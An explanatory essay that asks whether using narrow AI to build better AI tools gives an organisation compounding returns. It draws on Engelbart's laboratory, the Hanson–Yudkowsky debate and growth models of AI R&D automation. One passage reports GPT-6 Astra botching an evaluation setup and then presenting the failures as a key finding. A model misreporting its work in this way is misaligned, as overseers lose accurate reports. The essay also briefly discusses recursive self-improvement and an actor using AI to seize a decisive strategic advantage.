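# Compounding returns from using narrow AI to strengthen an organisation

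## What is claimed, and the premises it needs

Amplification is the use of AI to raise what an organisation's own people and systems can do. A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters amplifies its doctors. Selling the hospital that model is not amplification, though the seller may well use AI to amplify its own engineers. Most amplification helps someone do a job faster and has no further effect. But when the job is building AI tools, better tools make the toolmakers faster, so they produce the next tools sooner, and the organisation's gains might begin to compound.

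The idea predates current AI. Douglas Engelbart ran a laboratory along these lines in the 1960s, and the economist Robin Hanson later imagined a company, UberTool, that would grow rich this way. Interest has revived because AI developers use their own product to make the next version. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, argues that AI systems already automate a major component of AI research and development (R&D) and speed up everyone who works on it. That claim is only about speed, and much more would have to be true for an organisation to get growing returns or a lasting lead over others.

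### One organisation, ten toolmakers

Suppose a research organisation has 100 staff, each of whom produces one unit of research a year. The director assigns ten of them to work on AI tools for all 100 to use. Research output drops at once from 100 units to 90. It returns to 100 only if the tools make the remaining 90 researchers about 11% more productive. If the tools make them 20% more productive, output rises to 108.

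The ten toolmakers use their tools too. If their own work also goes 20% faster, they do what would have taken twelve people, and the next batch of tools comes sooner or is better. This is a reinvestable gain, meaning the part of an improvement that speeds up work on further improvements. The rise from 90 to 108, on its own, is a one-off gain, which lifts output once and leaves the next improvement as hard as before. For example, a program that writes and runs software tests helps the toolmakers first, while one that searches the literature on malaria helps the malaria researchers but not the people who write software.

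*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI that improves AI, makes the same distinction but sets a stricter test. Later work can benefit from the products of earlier stages without the system becoming more efficient at making further improvements. To show what the paper calls "positive recursive gain", a successor has to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one within the same limits on inputs and work. Accumulating useful tools would not pass this test, nor would building the sixth tool in half the time of the second because it was easier to build.

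Much of what the ten produce is AI infrastructure rather than finished tools. AI infrastructure is the shared data, computing power, software, tests and skills from which an organisation builds each new AI system. The ten would probably rent or download the underlying model and spend their months on the things around it: a cleaned archive of the organisation's past experiments, a set of test questions with known answers, time on a computing cluster, and a common program that connects models to the laboratory's databases. The usual phrase "digital infrastructure" covers hardware, software, networks and data centres. AI infrastructure also includes tests and skills because a toolmaker who cannot tell whether a new tool works has to find out by letting 90 colleagues use it.

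### Why the AI still counts as narrow

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Hardly anything the ten would use in 2026 is narrow by that definition, because they would use general-purpose models, which handle text, code, images and much else. But the argument about compounding depends on whether people still have to do part of the work. So narrow AI here will mean AI that is useful for a limited range of tasks and cannot run the organisation or its research alone.

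Narrowness in this sense comes in degrees. GreaterWrong's *Narrow AI*, a short encyclopedia entry, also treats it this way and places language models somewhere between a chess program and a person. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a way to put numbers on the degrees. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, split the work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. At 0 the AI adds nothing. At 2 it assists while a person drives and reviews everything, at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises, and at 5 it works end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but they give "only some of the work" a meaning. An organisation is using narrow AI as long as some of its essential tasks are rated below 5.

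Epoch is rather like the organisation in the example, and it has tested AI on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would not have accepted any of the work from a person without revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. However, Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first try, so Epoch took that task out of the evaluation and now partly automates it.

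The same split appears in AI research itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents (models that work through many steps with their own tools) the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results at 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The sample is small, and the graders knew that a machine had done the work, but when a different model repeated one of the projects, it went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

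AI capabilities are improving quickly. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Clark reports in Import AI that it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on evaluations of public models, that the abilities useful for AI R&D are growing fast and getting harder to measure. AI may therefore not stay narrow for as long as the director's plan takes to produce returns. If it doesn't, the organisation faces full automation, where people are no longer the limiting factor, and that requires a different argument.

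### Three things that go by the name of compounding

Business writers use "compounding" for almost any gain that lasts. McKinsey's *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* describes the data that Amazon collects from its shoppers as a "compounding, high-value asset" and points to $68 billion of advertising revenue in 2025. A growth rate can't be worked out from a single year's revenue, and at least three patterns would fit this figure. The table illustrates them with invented numbers, setting output at 100 when the first tools arrive.

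| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 20% | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Steady growth of 10% a year | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Rising rate: 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% | 100 | 105 | 116 | 133 | 159 | 199 |

After one year, output is highest with the one-off gain and lowest with the rising rate. By year 5 the order has reversed. In year 3 steady growth and the rising rate produce the same output, so a director who looked only at that year's output could not tell which of the two the organisation was following. Steady growth is also easy to mistake for acceleration, because the yearly additions get larger (10 units, then 11, then 12) even though the percentage stays the same.

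Compounding is growth in which each gain adds to the base from which the next is made. Its simplest form is steady percentage growth. Accelerating returns require more than this, because the percentage rate itself must rise while outside inputs are held fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) attach the same condition to what they call self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The condition matters because a director who hires more toolmakers every year can produce the growth in the bottom row of the table without any help from the tools.

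A feedback loop, in which an improvement today becomes an input to later improvement, could produce compounding returns without new hiring. The presence of a loop is weak evidence of compounding, because most technologies arguably have them, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Deciding whether new toolmakers count as an "outside" input also takes some care, since an organisation that pays them with money the old tools earned has closed a loop through its revenue.

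### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for the director's decision needs all of the following:

1. AI raises the organisation's output, and not only the speed of single tasks.
2. Part of the gain reaches the work of making better tools.
3. Successive gains do not shrink too fast.
4. The organisation keeps the gain while others do not catch up.
5. Building capability serves the organisation's aims better than pursuing them directly now.

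Weaker conclusions need fewer of the premises. Premise 1 is enough to justify buying a tool that costs less than it brings in. The first three together give compounding, and acceleration too if the loop is strong enough. With the fourth, that growth becomes an advantage over others. The conclusion that the director was right to move the ten needs the fifth as well. Evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole argument, a point Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about chains of events that end in catastrophe.

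A task can get faster without the organisation producing more. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of the week writing code, and AI doubles the speed at which they do it. Each saves half a day. If all 90 put that half day into equally useful research, output rises by 11%, just enough to make up for the ten missing colleagues. The gain may be smaller if every experiment has to queue for one shared instrument, because finishing the code sooner then only means a longer wait. The instrument is a bottleneck, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. Uplift, meaning how much more people accomplish with AI than they would without it, can be large for coding and close to zero for the organisation. If premise 1 fails in this way, the organisation still produces 90 units of research, even though its 90 researchers work faster.

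Without premise 2, the organisation still gains from each new tool, but the tools arrive only as fast as ten unaided toolmakers can build them. Some of the gain is normally lost before it gets back to the toolmakers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop that includes human researchers. AI makes research more productive, but only a fraction of the potential gain makes it through development, and that fraction returns after a delay as capability in the AI's tested successor. For example, the toolmakers may write code 20% faster while checking each new tool still takes three months.

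The gains from the loop can also stay inside it. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration confined to the abilities that improve AI algorithms, with little effect on the wider economy. (They call these abilities "narrow", a different use of the word.) In the organisation, ten people would build ever better tools for building tools, while 90 researchers worked much as before. Premise 1 would then fail even though premise 2 held.

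Now suppose the tools help everyone, but each round of improvement yields half as much as the one before. From a base of 100, the organisation gains 20 units, then 10, then 5, and never passes 140, however long the ten keep at it. When premise 3 fails this badly, output levels off somewhat above where it began. But "too fast" is a matter of degree. If each round yields 95% as much as the last, output still has a ceiling, at 500, but it reaches about 190 after five rounds, which would satisfy most directors. Growth theory gives the exact conditions under which gains die out, compound or accelerate.

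Even if the growth continues, a rival can rent the same model, read the same papers and hire two of the ten. McKinsey offers Amazon as a case where copying is hard, because its private records of searches, purchases and deliveries improve its forecasts and recommendations in ways that competitors without comparable data struggle to match. *Narrow AI Nanny* goes much further and examines how one actor could use narrow AI alone to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to control what everyone else does, and then prevent anyone from creating superintelligence. If premise 4 fails, the organisation loses its lead but keeps its output. That is a bad result for a company that wanted market share, but a charity that wants a malaria vaccine may welcome it, because the other laboratories looking for one have better tools too.

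The director could still be wrong even if the first four premises are all true. Suppose the ten need a year to deliver anything, and output then runs at 108 units a year. The organisation is 10 units behind after one year and 2 behind after two, and pulls ahead only in the second quarter of the third. If its grant runs for two years, or it studies an outbreak that will be over by then, the ten should have stayed on their projects. They should also have stayed if equally good tools were about to come on the market anyway, or if becoming more capable would damage something else the organisation cares about. Faster growth shortens the wait, but the reasoning that justified moving the first ten people then also justifies moving twenty, and later fifty, and gives no basis for deciding when any of them should go back to research.

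## Engelbart's laboratory and the imaginary company UberTool

The director's plan has a precedent. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, proposed that a small team should build computer tools and use them to build better ones. He found sponsors, hired the team and kept it going for more than a decade. His laboratory pioneered many of the ways people now use computers before it fell apart. In 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over why it had never pulled ahead of everyone else.

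### The 1962 programme

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wanted to make people better at solving complex problems by improving the whole system of a trained person and that person's equipment, language and working methods. His first illustration is an architect who works at a screen with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect enters the floors and walls. The clerk redraws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The clerk amplifies the architect's work but can't do it alone, because the architect still makes every design decision.

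Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, for nine reasons. Several are practical: a programmer can work on realistic problems alone, a program has an exact form that a computer can process, and it is easy to check whether the program works. The ninth is a feedback loop. Because the researchers would have to write a great many programs, they would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong", and any tool that helped programmers would speed up the research.

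Four to six people would work on getting better at whatever programming their own research required. They would start with simple tools for writing and editing text and work up to harder ones, using each new feature as soon as it ran. Engelbart wanted the early tools to be quick and rough because they would help the team build the harder ones, and because careful engineering might be wasted if the team dropped the idea behind a tool.

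Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he thought the team needed only enough method to recognise an improvement and to compare two rival ones. If the tools worked, he expected people to be obviously faster at writing a program to order or finding faults in someone else's. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, he thought the team should then use more scientific methods. A team that measures itself this loosely will notice if its speed doubles, but it can hardly tell a gain of 20% from one of 2%, and the later dispute about Engelbart's laboratory is over a difference of that size.

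### A, B and C

Engelbart later turned the plan into a general model of organisations. *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1991), which he wrote with his daughter Christina, distinguishes three kinds of activity. A is the organisation's ordinary work, B improves how it does A, and C improves how it does B. In an example from *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, a guide on the website devoted to his work, medical researchers looking for a cure are doing A. Colleagues who introduce a better technique for running the research are doing B. Anyone who improves how those colleagues choose a pilot group, test the technique and learn from the result is doing C.

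In the organisation with ten toolmakers, the malaria experiments are A, and building the program that searches the malaria literature is part of B. The toolmakers' test questions are part of C because they make it quicker to judge each new tool.

The case for C starts with Engelbart's concession, in his IBM talk *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003), that the return on B investments begins to fall at some point. Spending on C makes every later B project more productive, and each B project makes A more productive, so the organisation gets what he called "a kind of compound return". Engelbart and Engelbart add that the best targets are skills that all three activities depend on, such as spotting needs and learning from results, because improving them also helps the improvers. For example, according to Engelbart, the SRI team built hyperlinks to keep track of its own work, more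 than two decades before the web.

A single improvement in C still raises the pace of toolmaking only once. For the pace to keep rising, C has to keep improving itself, and the model doesn't explain why returns to C shouldn't diminish when returns to B do.

Engelbart also wanted organisations to share their C work, even with competitors, because he thought most of it was generic. He pointed to companies that had jointly developed standards and benchmarks for quality control. He was trying to raise everyone's ability to improve, and that difference matters when using his laboratory as evidence about secretive companies.

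### What the laboratory built, and how it broke up

The money came in early 1963 from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Engelbart (1986), in *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, recalls a very unproductive first year. ARPA had asked the team to connect a display to a shared computer in Santa Monica, at the other end of California, instead of using its own machine. The minicomputer that handled the connection cost over $100,000 and had about 12 kilobytes of memory, and after a crash someone had to reload the program from paper tape. An unexpected offer from NASA saved the project. It allowed the team to equip itself and begin building the On-Line System (NLS).

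The team used the experimental computer aids it was developing to produce its project report, SRI's *Study For The Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967). On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration, later known as the "mother of all demos", included the first public showing of a mouse, along with on-screen text editing, hypertext and video conferencing. Irby, in *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, also credits him with the first two-dimensional editing system and the first demonstration of people viewing a shared screen.

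The decline began soon afterwards. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) gives the fullest account. In 1970 and 1971 several of NLS's creators, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Xerox redesigned the system around ease of use, which Engelbart thought mattered only to beginners.

The staff who stayed also had to run the information centre for ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet. Engelbart had volunteered the laboratory for this role because he expected the network's users to become the next users of NLS, but most of them wanted a library. His own staff filed more than 30,000 documents in the NLS Journal, an archive with links and a built-in mail system, but the Journal never spread beyond the laboratory. It served people logged in to one shared computer, while researchers elsewhere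 already had simpler mail programs that met their needs.

A team that builds for itself gets very quick feedback, but only about its own needs. Richard Watson, a senior staff member, reported in January 1972 that outsiders regarded the centre as "somewhat of a joke". In 1973 he identified a conflict between research and service. The researchers kept changing the system, while the network's users needed it to work. The staff often saw the users' needs in terms of what NLS could do.

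Relations inside the laboratory were also bad. In 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into discussion groups with at least two hours of compulsory meetings a week, and people used them to complain about unclear roles and goals. Some then turned to est, a self-help seminar then fashionable in the area, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald treat this episode as the beginning of the collapse. Part of their account relies on a lightly fictionalised memoir, though its author and other former staff later confirmed the outline.

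By one account, ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974. Engelbart remembers significant support until 1977, but says that from 1974 more and more of it was for work that other organisations had specified, and that his own line of research virtually stopped. In 1977 SRI transferred the system to the company Tymshare. By his count, the staff had grown from about 18 in 1969 to about 45 in 1976, so the laboratory was at its largest after the research it existed for had virtually stopped. Sponsors had paid for that growth, so the headcount doesn't show whether the tools were speeding up the work of the people who built them.

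The participants and the historians disagree about the cause. Bardini and Friedewald emphasise the failure to understand each new group of users, as well as conflicts among the staff. Christina Engelbart, in *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, blames rival ideas that attracted the sponsors, including office automation, AI and personal computers. Her father concluded that he couldn't fault the market for refusing something it wasn't ready for. All three explanations concern people and money, and leave open whether the loop itself worked.

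### A company that keeps everything to itself

Hanson discussed this loop in a series of blog posts in November 2008, which open Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second, and tools can aid each other in a circle. When the circle is short and each link is strong, the whole set may improve unusually fast for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

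He then asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist reading a business plan from UberTool Corp. The company has found a promising set of tools that aid one another, and it wants to spend millions pushing them through such a storm. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and concentrate on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stay secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. UberTool needs most of its gains to reach its toolmakers, those gains not to shrink for a long time, and nobody to copy them.

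Hanson wrote the next day that Engelbart had come closest, of anyone he knew of, to trying UberTool's approach. Engelbart recognised early that computer tools were especially good at improving one another, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". Hanson added that the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

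He doesn't think that Engelbart lacked some crucial idea, and he believes that even travelling through time to see modern software would have made little difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools. The laboratory's mail system fits this explanation well. It had linking, cataloguing and mailing lists, but no simple way to send a message from one computer to another, which scattered users would soon have asked for.

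The laboratory is a poor test of UberTool, though. Engelbart demonstrated his tools in public, urged organisations to share their methods and relied on government contracts. Hanson notes that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. The laboratory's failure to dominate any industry is weak evidence about whether a company could keep such gains, because Engelbart did not try to keep them. Hanson's remark about the team's productivity bears more directly on compounding, but he gives no measurement to support it. Christina Engelbart holds the opposite view, that the laboratory learned faster and faster and probably produced more innovations than any other computer laboratory. She gives no measurement of its learning speed either, and a list of inventions can't show whether the later ones took less work than the earlier ones.

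### An expected 20% and a real 2%

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believed that a sufficiently capable AI could improve itself very fast. Hanson had asked why, if UberTool was implausible, anyone should expect such rapid improvement from a small team of AI minds, so Yudkowsky had to explain what Engelbart's tools lacked. On 25 November he suggested that a computer gives its user perhaps a 10% advantage at various problems, and that people still do most of the work of making better computers. He wrote that things might have gone differently if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

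Hanson challenged the figure, asking whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant 10% as a generous estimate of how much computers make people more intelligent, and he agreed that the gain on some tasks, such as difficult calculations, is far larger. But he argued that office work doesn't produce better tools, and that only "reinvestable improvement" counts. He doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, and pointed out that some programmers still swore by Emacs, an old text editor.

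He answered more fully the next day in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart had written enthusiastically and accurately about how much easier it would be to revise text on a screen. But if he had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would really be 2%, because the tool doesn't help with the hidden mental work of finding good arguments and sentences.

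We can get roughly these figures by supposing that Engelbart thought a third of a writer's time went into retyping and rearranging pages. A word processor that halved that time would save a sixth of the total, and the writer would produce 20% more. If the true share is only a thirtieth, an equally good word processor saves a sixtieth of the total time and raises output by just under 2%.

Inventing new tools depends heavily on the hidden part, so Yudkowsky expected little of the gain to return to the toolmakers. He describes this with the number k, used here for the reinvestment factor, which is the next round's gain divided by this round's. In one of his examples, a 50% boost to productivity leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. The factor is 0.2 in the first step and 0.1 in the second, and the team levels off at about 67% more productive than when it started. A director would welcome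 that gain, but it is far too small to take over the world. Yudkowsky compares it to a program that speeds itself up once and then cannot improve further.

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart made a second mistake by imagining users as capable as himself. He gives the example of the Windows Vista shutdown menu, which 43 people at Microsoft had a say in and argued about for over a year, with an unimpressive result. They had far better computers than Engelbart did, but no software had made them as capable as he was.

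The 2% is an illustration, and Yudkowsky admits that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. That paper does consider hidden mental work. Engelbart divides human information processing into conscious and unconscious kinds, though nearly everything he proposes to build helps with the conscious kind. He also chose programming partly because so much of the material is explicit. A tool that finds every place where a program uses a given variable does some of the programmer's searching and remembering, as well as the typing. The share of the work that his tools could help with may have been well above the thirtieth in the typewriter example, at least while the team was writing programs rather than deciding which ones to write.

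Hanson's challenge is also partly justified. A gain of 10% is surely too low for a toolmaker who has all of modern computing over one who has none. The day after his Engelbart post, Yudkowsky noted that people routinely use one programming language to build another, and use theorem-proving software to help design chips. But his doubts about the mouse concern what one laboratory added to existing computers, which could easily be small even if computing as a whole has made toolmakers many times more productive. A very large total would fit Hanson's view, since a whole industry took half a century to accumulate it.

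### What one laboratory can show

If NLS had made the team 20% faster at toolmaking every year, after ten years the team would have been working at six times its original speed, and even Engelbart's loose way of measuring would have detected that. Bardini and Friedewald describe no such gain. At a meeting in February 1972, staff complained that the laboratory put hurried, makeshift systems into use and never redesigned them, which sounds like the quick and rough approach of 1962 without the redesign that was supposed to follow. The case therefore counts against the idea that a skilled team will make large compounding gains once it has the right ideas, a feedback loop and ten years.

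Engelbart's case can't show which obstacle was decisive, because they all arrived together. If Yudkowsky is right, the laboratory would have levelled off even with a contented staff and unlimited money. On Hanson's account, it needed a much larger community around it. If the historians are right, a laboratory that understood its users and quarrelled less might have gone on improving for years. Hanson picked Engelbart as the closest match to the UberTool plan, so the case doesn't show how often more modest versions succeed.

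Yudkowsky's explanation would change most if the tools could do some of the thinking. If a tool halves the time needed for half of a writer's work, including working out the arguments, output rises by a third instead of 2%. He expected a different story if UberTool "was itself a mind" and could automate more and more of the outside world's intellectual labour. Narrow AI falls somewhere between Engelbart's mouse and such a mind. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering, which Engelbart's tools never could, but not acceptable research. The hidden part of the work has become smaller, but as long as people have to do the rest of it, it still limits how much of each gain feeds back.

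The historians' explanation would change less. A laboratory whose tools write most of its programs loses less when two of its best programmers leave for Xerox. But it can still misjudge what its sponsors and users want, just as badly as before and more quickly.

Hanson's explanation is that the laboratory had too few builders and too few users. AI agents that can write and test programs could stand in for some of the missing builders and try thousands of small variations that 45 people would never get round to. Users are harder to replace, because much of what they contribute comes from trying a tool in a workplace its makers have never seen. As long as UberTool keeps its tools to itself, it has no outside users, so its toolmakers can learn only from one another, as Engelbart's staff did through the Journal.

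## When gains die out, compound or accelerate

The day before he wrote about Engelbart's laboratory, Yudkowsky had worked through a simpler case, a program that improves itself. A compiler translates code into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they run faster. Because the compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code and produce a copy that does exactly the same job in less time. Running the faster copy on the code gains nothing more, because it makes the same improvements as before.

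Yudkowsky describes an exception (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Suppose the compiler always runs out of time before it has searched for every possible improvement. A faster copy then gets further through the search and finds a few more. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and k, the reinvestment factor, is 0.2, each later gain is a fifth the size of the one before. The compiler is 24% faster than the original after two passes and 24.8% faster after three, and the total gain never exceeds 25%.

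The 25% follows from a short piece of algebra. Call the first gain g and the total of all gains S:

S = g + gk + gk² + gk³ + …

Multiplying everything by k gives the same list without its first term:

kS = gk + gk² + gk³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − kS = g, so S = g/(1 − k). For the compiler, that is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The formula also gives the ceilings from the director's example, where the first gain was 20 units: 140 when k is 0.5 and 500 when k is 0.95.

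When k is just below 1, small differences in k change the ceiling a lot. Lowering k from 0.95 to 0.9 brings the ceiling down from 500 to 300, and a director would struggle to tell the two values apart from a few rounds of results. If k is exactly 1, every round adds another 20 units and there is no ceiling, but this still falls short of steady percentage growth. Growing by 20% every round means adding 20, then 24, then 28.8, which takes a k of 1.2.

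Yudkowsky borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago withdrew a control rod in small steps from a pile of uranium and graphite. For most of the day the radiation rose after each step and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. When k reached 1.0006 the radiation kept rising and doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off.

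Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact. One uranium atom splits much like another, but a program can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k may fall as the improvements run out. That seems to have happened to EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. EURISKO solved problems with rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the ones it used for writing rules. This loop was more complete than anything in Engelbart's laboratory. EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a person before. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped weed out bad rules.

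### Growth without rounds

Most organisations don't improve in neat rounds, so economists usually describe growth by its pace at each moment. Let A be the level of technology. For the director, A might be how productive the tools make the toolmakers. The simplest growth equation is:

pace of improvement = Aᵉ

The exponent e is the total elasticity, so a 1% rise in A raises the pace by about e%. Quadrupling A doubles the pace if e is 0.5 and quadruples it if e is 1. If e is 0, A has no effect on the pace. The table starts from A = 1 and holds all outside inputs fixed.

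| Periods elapsed | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.25 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 6 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite |

You can check these numbers without the calculus needed to derive them. Except when e is exactly 1, the level after t periods is [1 + (1 − e)t] raised to the power 1/(1 − e). For e = 0.5 and four periods, that is 3 squared, or 9. For e = 1.2, it is 0.2 to the power −5, which equals 5 to the power 5, or 3,125. One period later, the number in square brackets is zero, so the formula requires dividing by zero. When e is 1, the level multiplies by about 2.718 every period, reaching about 55 after four.

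No organisation will reach infinity in period 5, so the result means that before then, something the equation treats as fixed will change or something it treats as unlimited will run out.

The percentage growth rate is the pace divided by the level. It starts at 100% per period in every column. By period 4 it has fallen to 33% when e is 0.5 and is still 100% when e is 1. It has risen to 500% when e is 1.2, the only column that shows accelerating returns.

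This threshold of 1 for e is different from the threshold of 1 for k. Output has a ceiling if k stays at some value below 1, but it can grow without limit when e is below 1, though at a falling percentage rate. In the column for e = 0.5, the level rises by 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and then 2.75. Each gain is larger than the last, so k is above 1 the whole time, even though the elasticity is only half of what steady percentage growth requires. The compiler does much worse. When its speed rises by about 3%, from 120 to 124, its next gain shrinks from 4 points to 0.8.

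When someone reports that a feedback loop is "below the threshold", it matters which threshold they mean, because the organisation could be about to level off at 25% above where it began or be on course to multiply its output by nine.

Yudkowsky expected that if an AI rewrote its own methods of thinking, its gains would either die out quickly or explode, because he thought anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Under the equation, steady exponential growth does need an e of exactly 1, but growth slows without stopping over a wide range of values below 1. Near the threshold, the exact value also makes little difference for some time. After four periods the level is 47 if e is 0.98 and 65 if e is 1.02, and in the second case the explosion is still 46 periods away. In *New report*, a 2013 summary of a longer paper, Yudkowsky called for people on every side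 to write down their return curves, so that they could check which ones were already inconsistent with history.

### Two loops in one developer

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total elasticity from parts that a company could, in principle, measure. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

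Two loops connect A to how fast A improves. The self-feedback loop would exist without any AI. Past discoveries can make the next one easier, by giving researchers something to build on, or harder, because researchers have already made the easy ones. In the capability loop, more efficient training produces more capable models, which help researchers find the next improvement.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links, and the total elasticity is the sum of the loops' strengths. If the total is more than 1, growth accelerates without extra people or computing power.

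As an invented example, suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace by 0.4% through self-feedback. It also makes the models 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by 0.8%. The capability loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the two loops total 0.8, so growth continues but slows in percentage terms. Now suppose the models get better at research, so that each 1% of capability raises the pace by 1.4%. The capability loop rises to 0.7 and the total to 1.1, so growth accelerates, though neither loop would be strong enough alone. Because the links in a loop multiply, one very weak link can also make the whole loop weak. For example, more capable models hardly help if nobody has time to test what they suggest.

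Revenue and data can close further loops, which make the condition easier to meet.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

The evidence about the self-feedback loop in older industries is fairly good, and it is discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, for the finding that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady growth in those industries has required ever more research.

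If the ten toolmakers face an elasticity of 0.5 and get no help from AI, the percentage growth rate of their technology falls by 29% each time its level doubles. To keep the rate constant, the director would need 14 toolmakers after the first doubling, 20 after the second and 320 after the tenth. The director may need even more, because these figures assume that twice as many toolmakers do twice as much useful work. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, additional researchers may duplicate one another's efforts or struggle to divide up the most valuable work.

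Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies of software and AI algorithms, including a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which estimate that self-feedback alone is too weak to cause acceleration. The argument that AI differs from farming depends on the capability loop, because a better model, unlike better wheat, can do some of the research on its successor.

The argument is strongest if AI does all of the research. Each improvement in software efficiency would then let the same computers run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if models reached that standard without needing more computing power than they use today. Research would still have diminishing returns, but the AI workforce might grow fast enough to more than offset them.

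Whether progress would accelerate or fade depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 1.5, doubling the AI workforce eventually produces one and a half doublings of efficiency. These enlarge the workforce by more than the original doubling did, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each enlargement is smaller than the last and progress fades.

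Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's in about a year and a half.

Those conditions are demanding, and the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for their earlier work. The computing needed for experiments could also limit progress. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Small experiments may be enough, but this is still unsettled.

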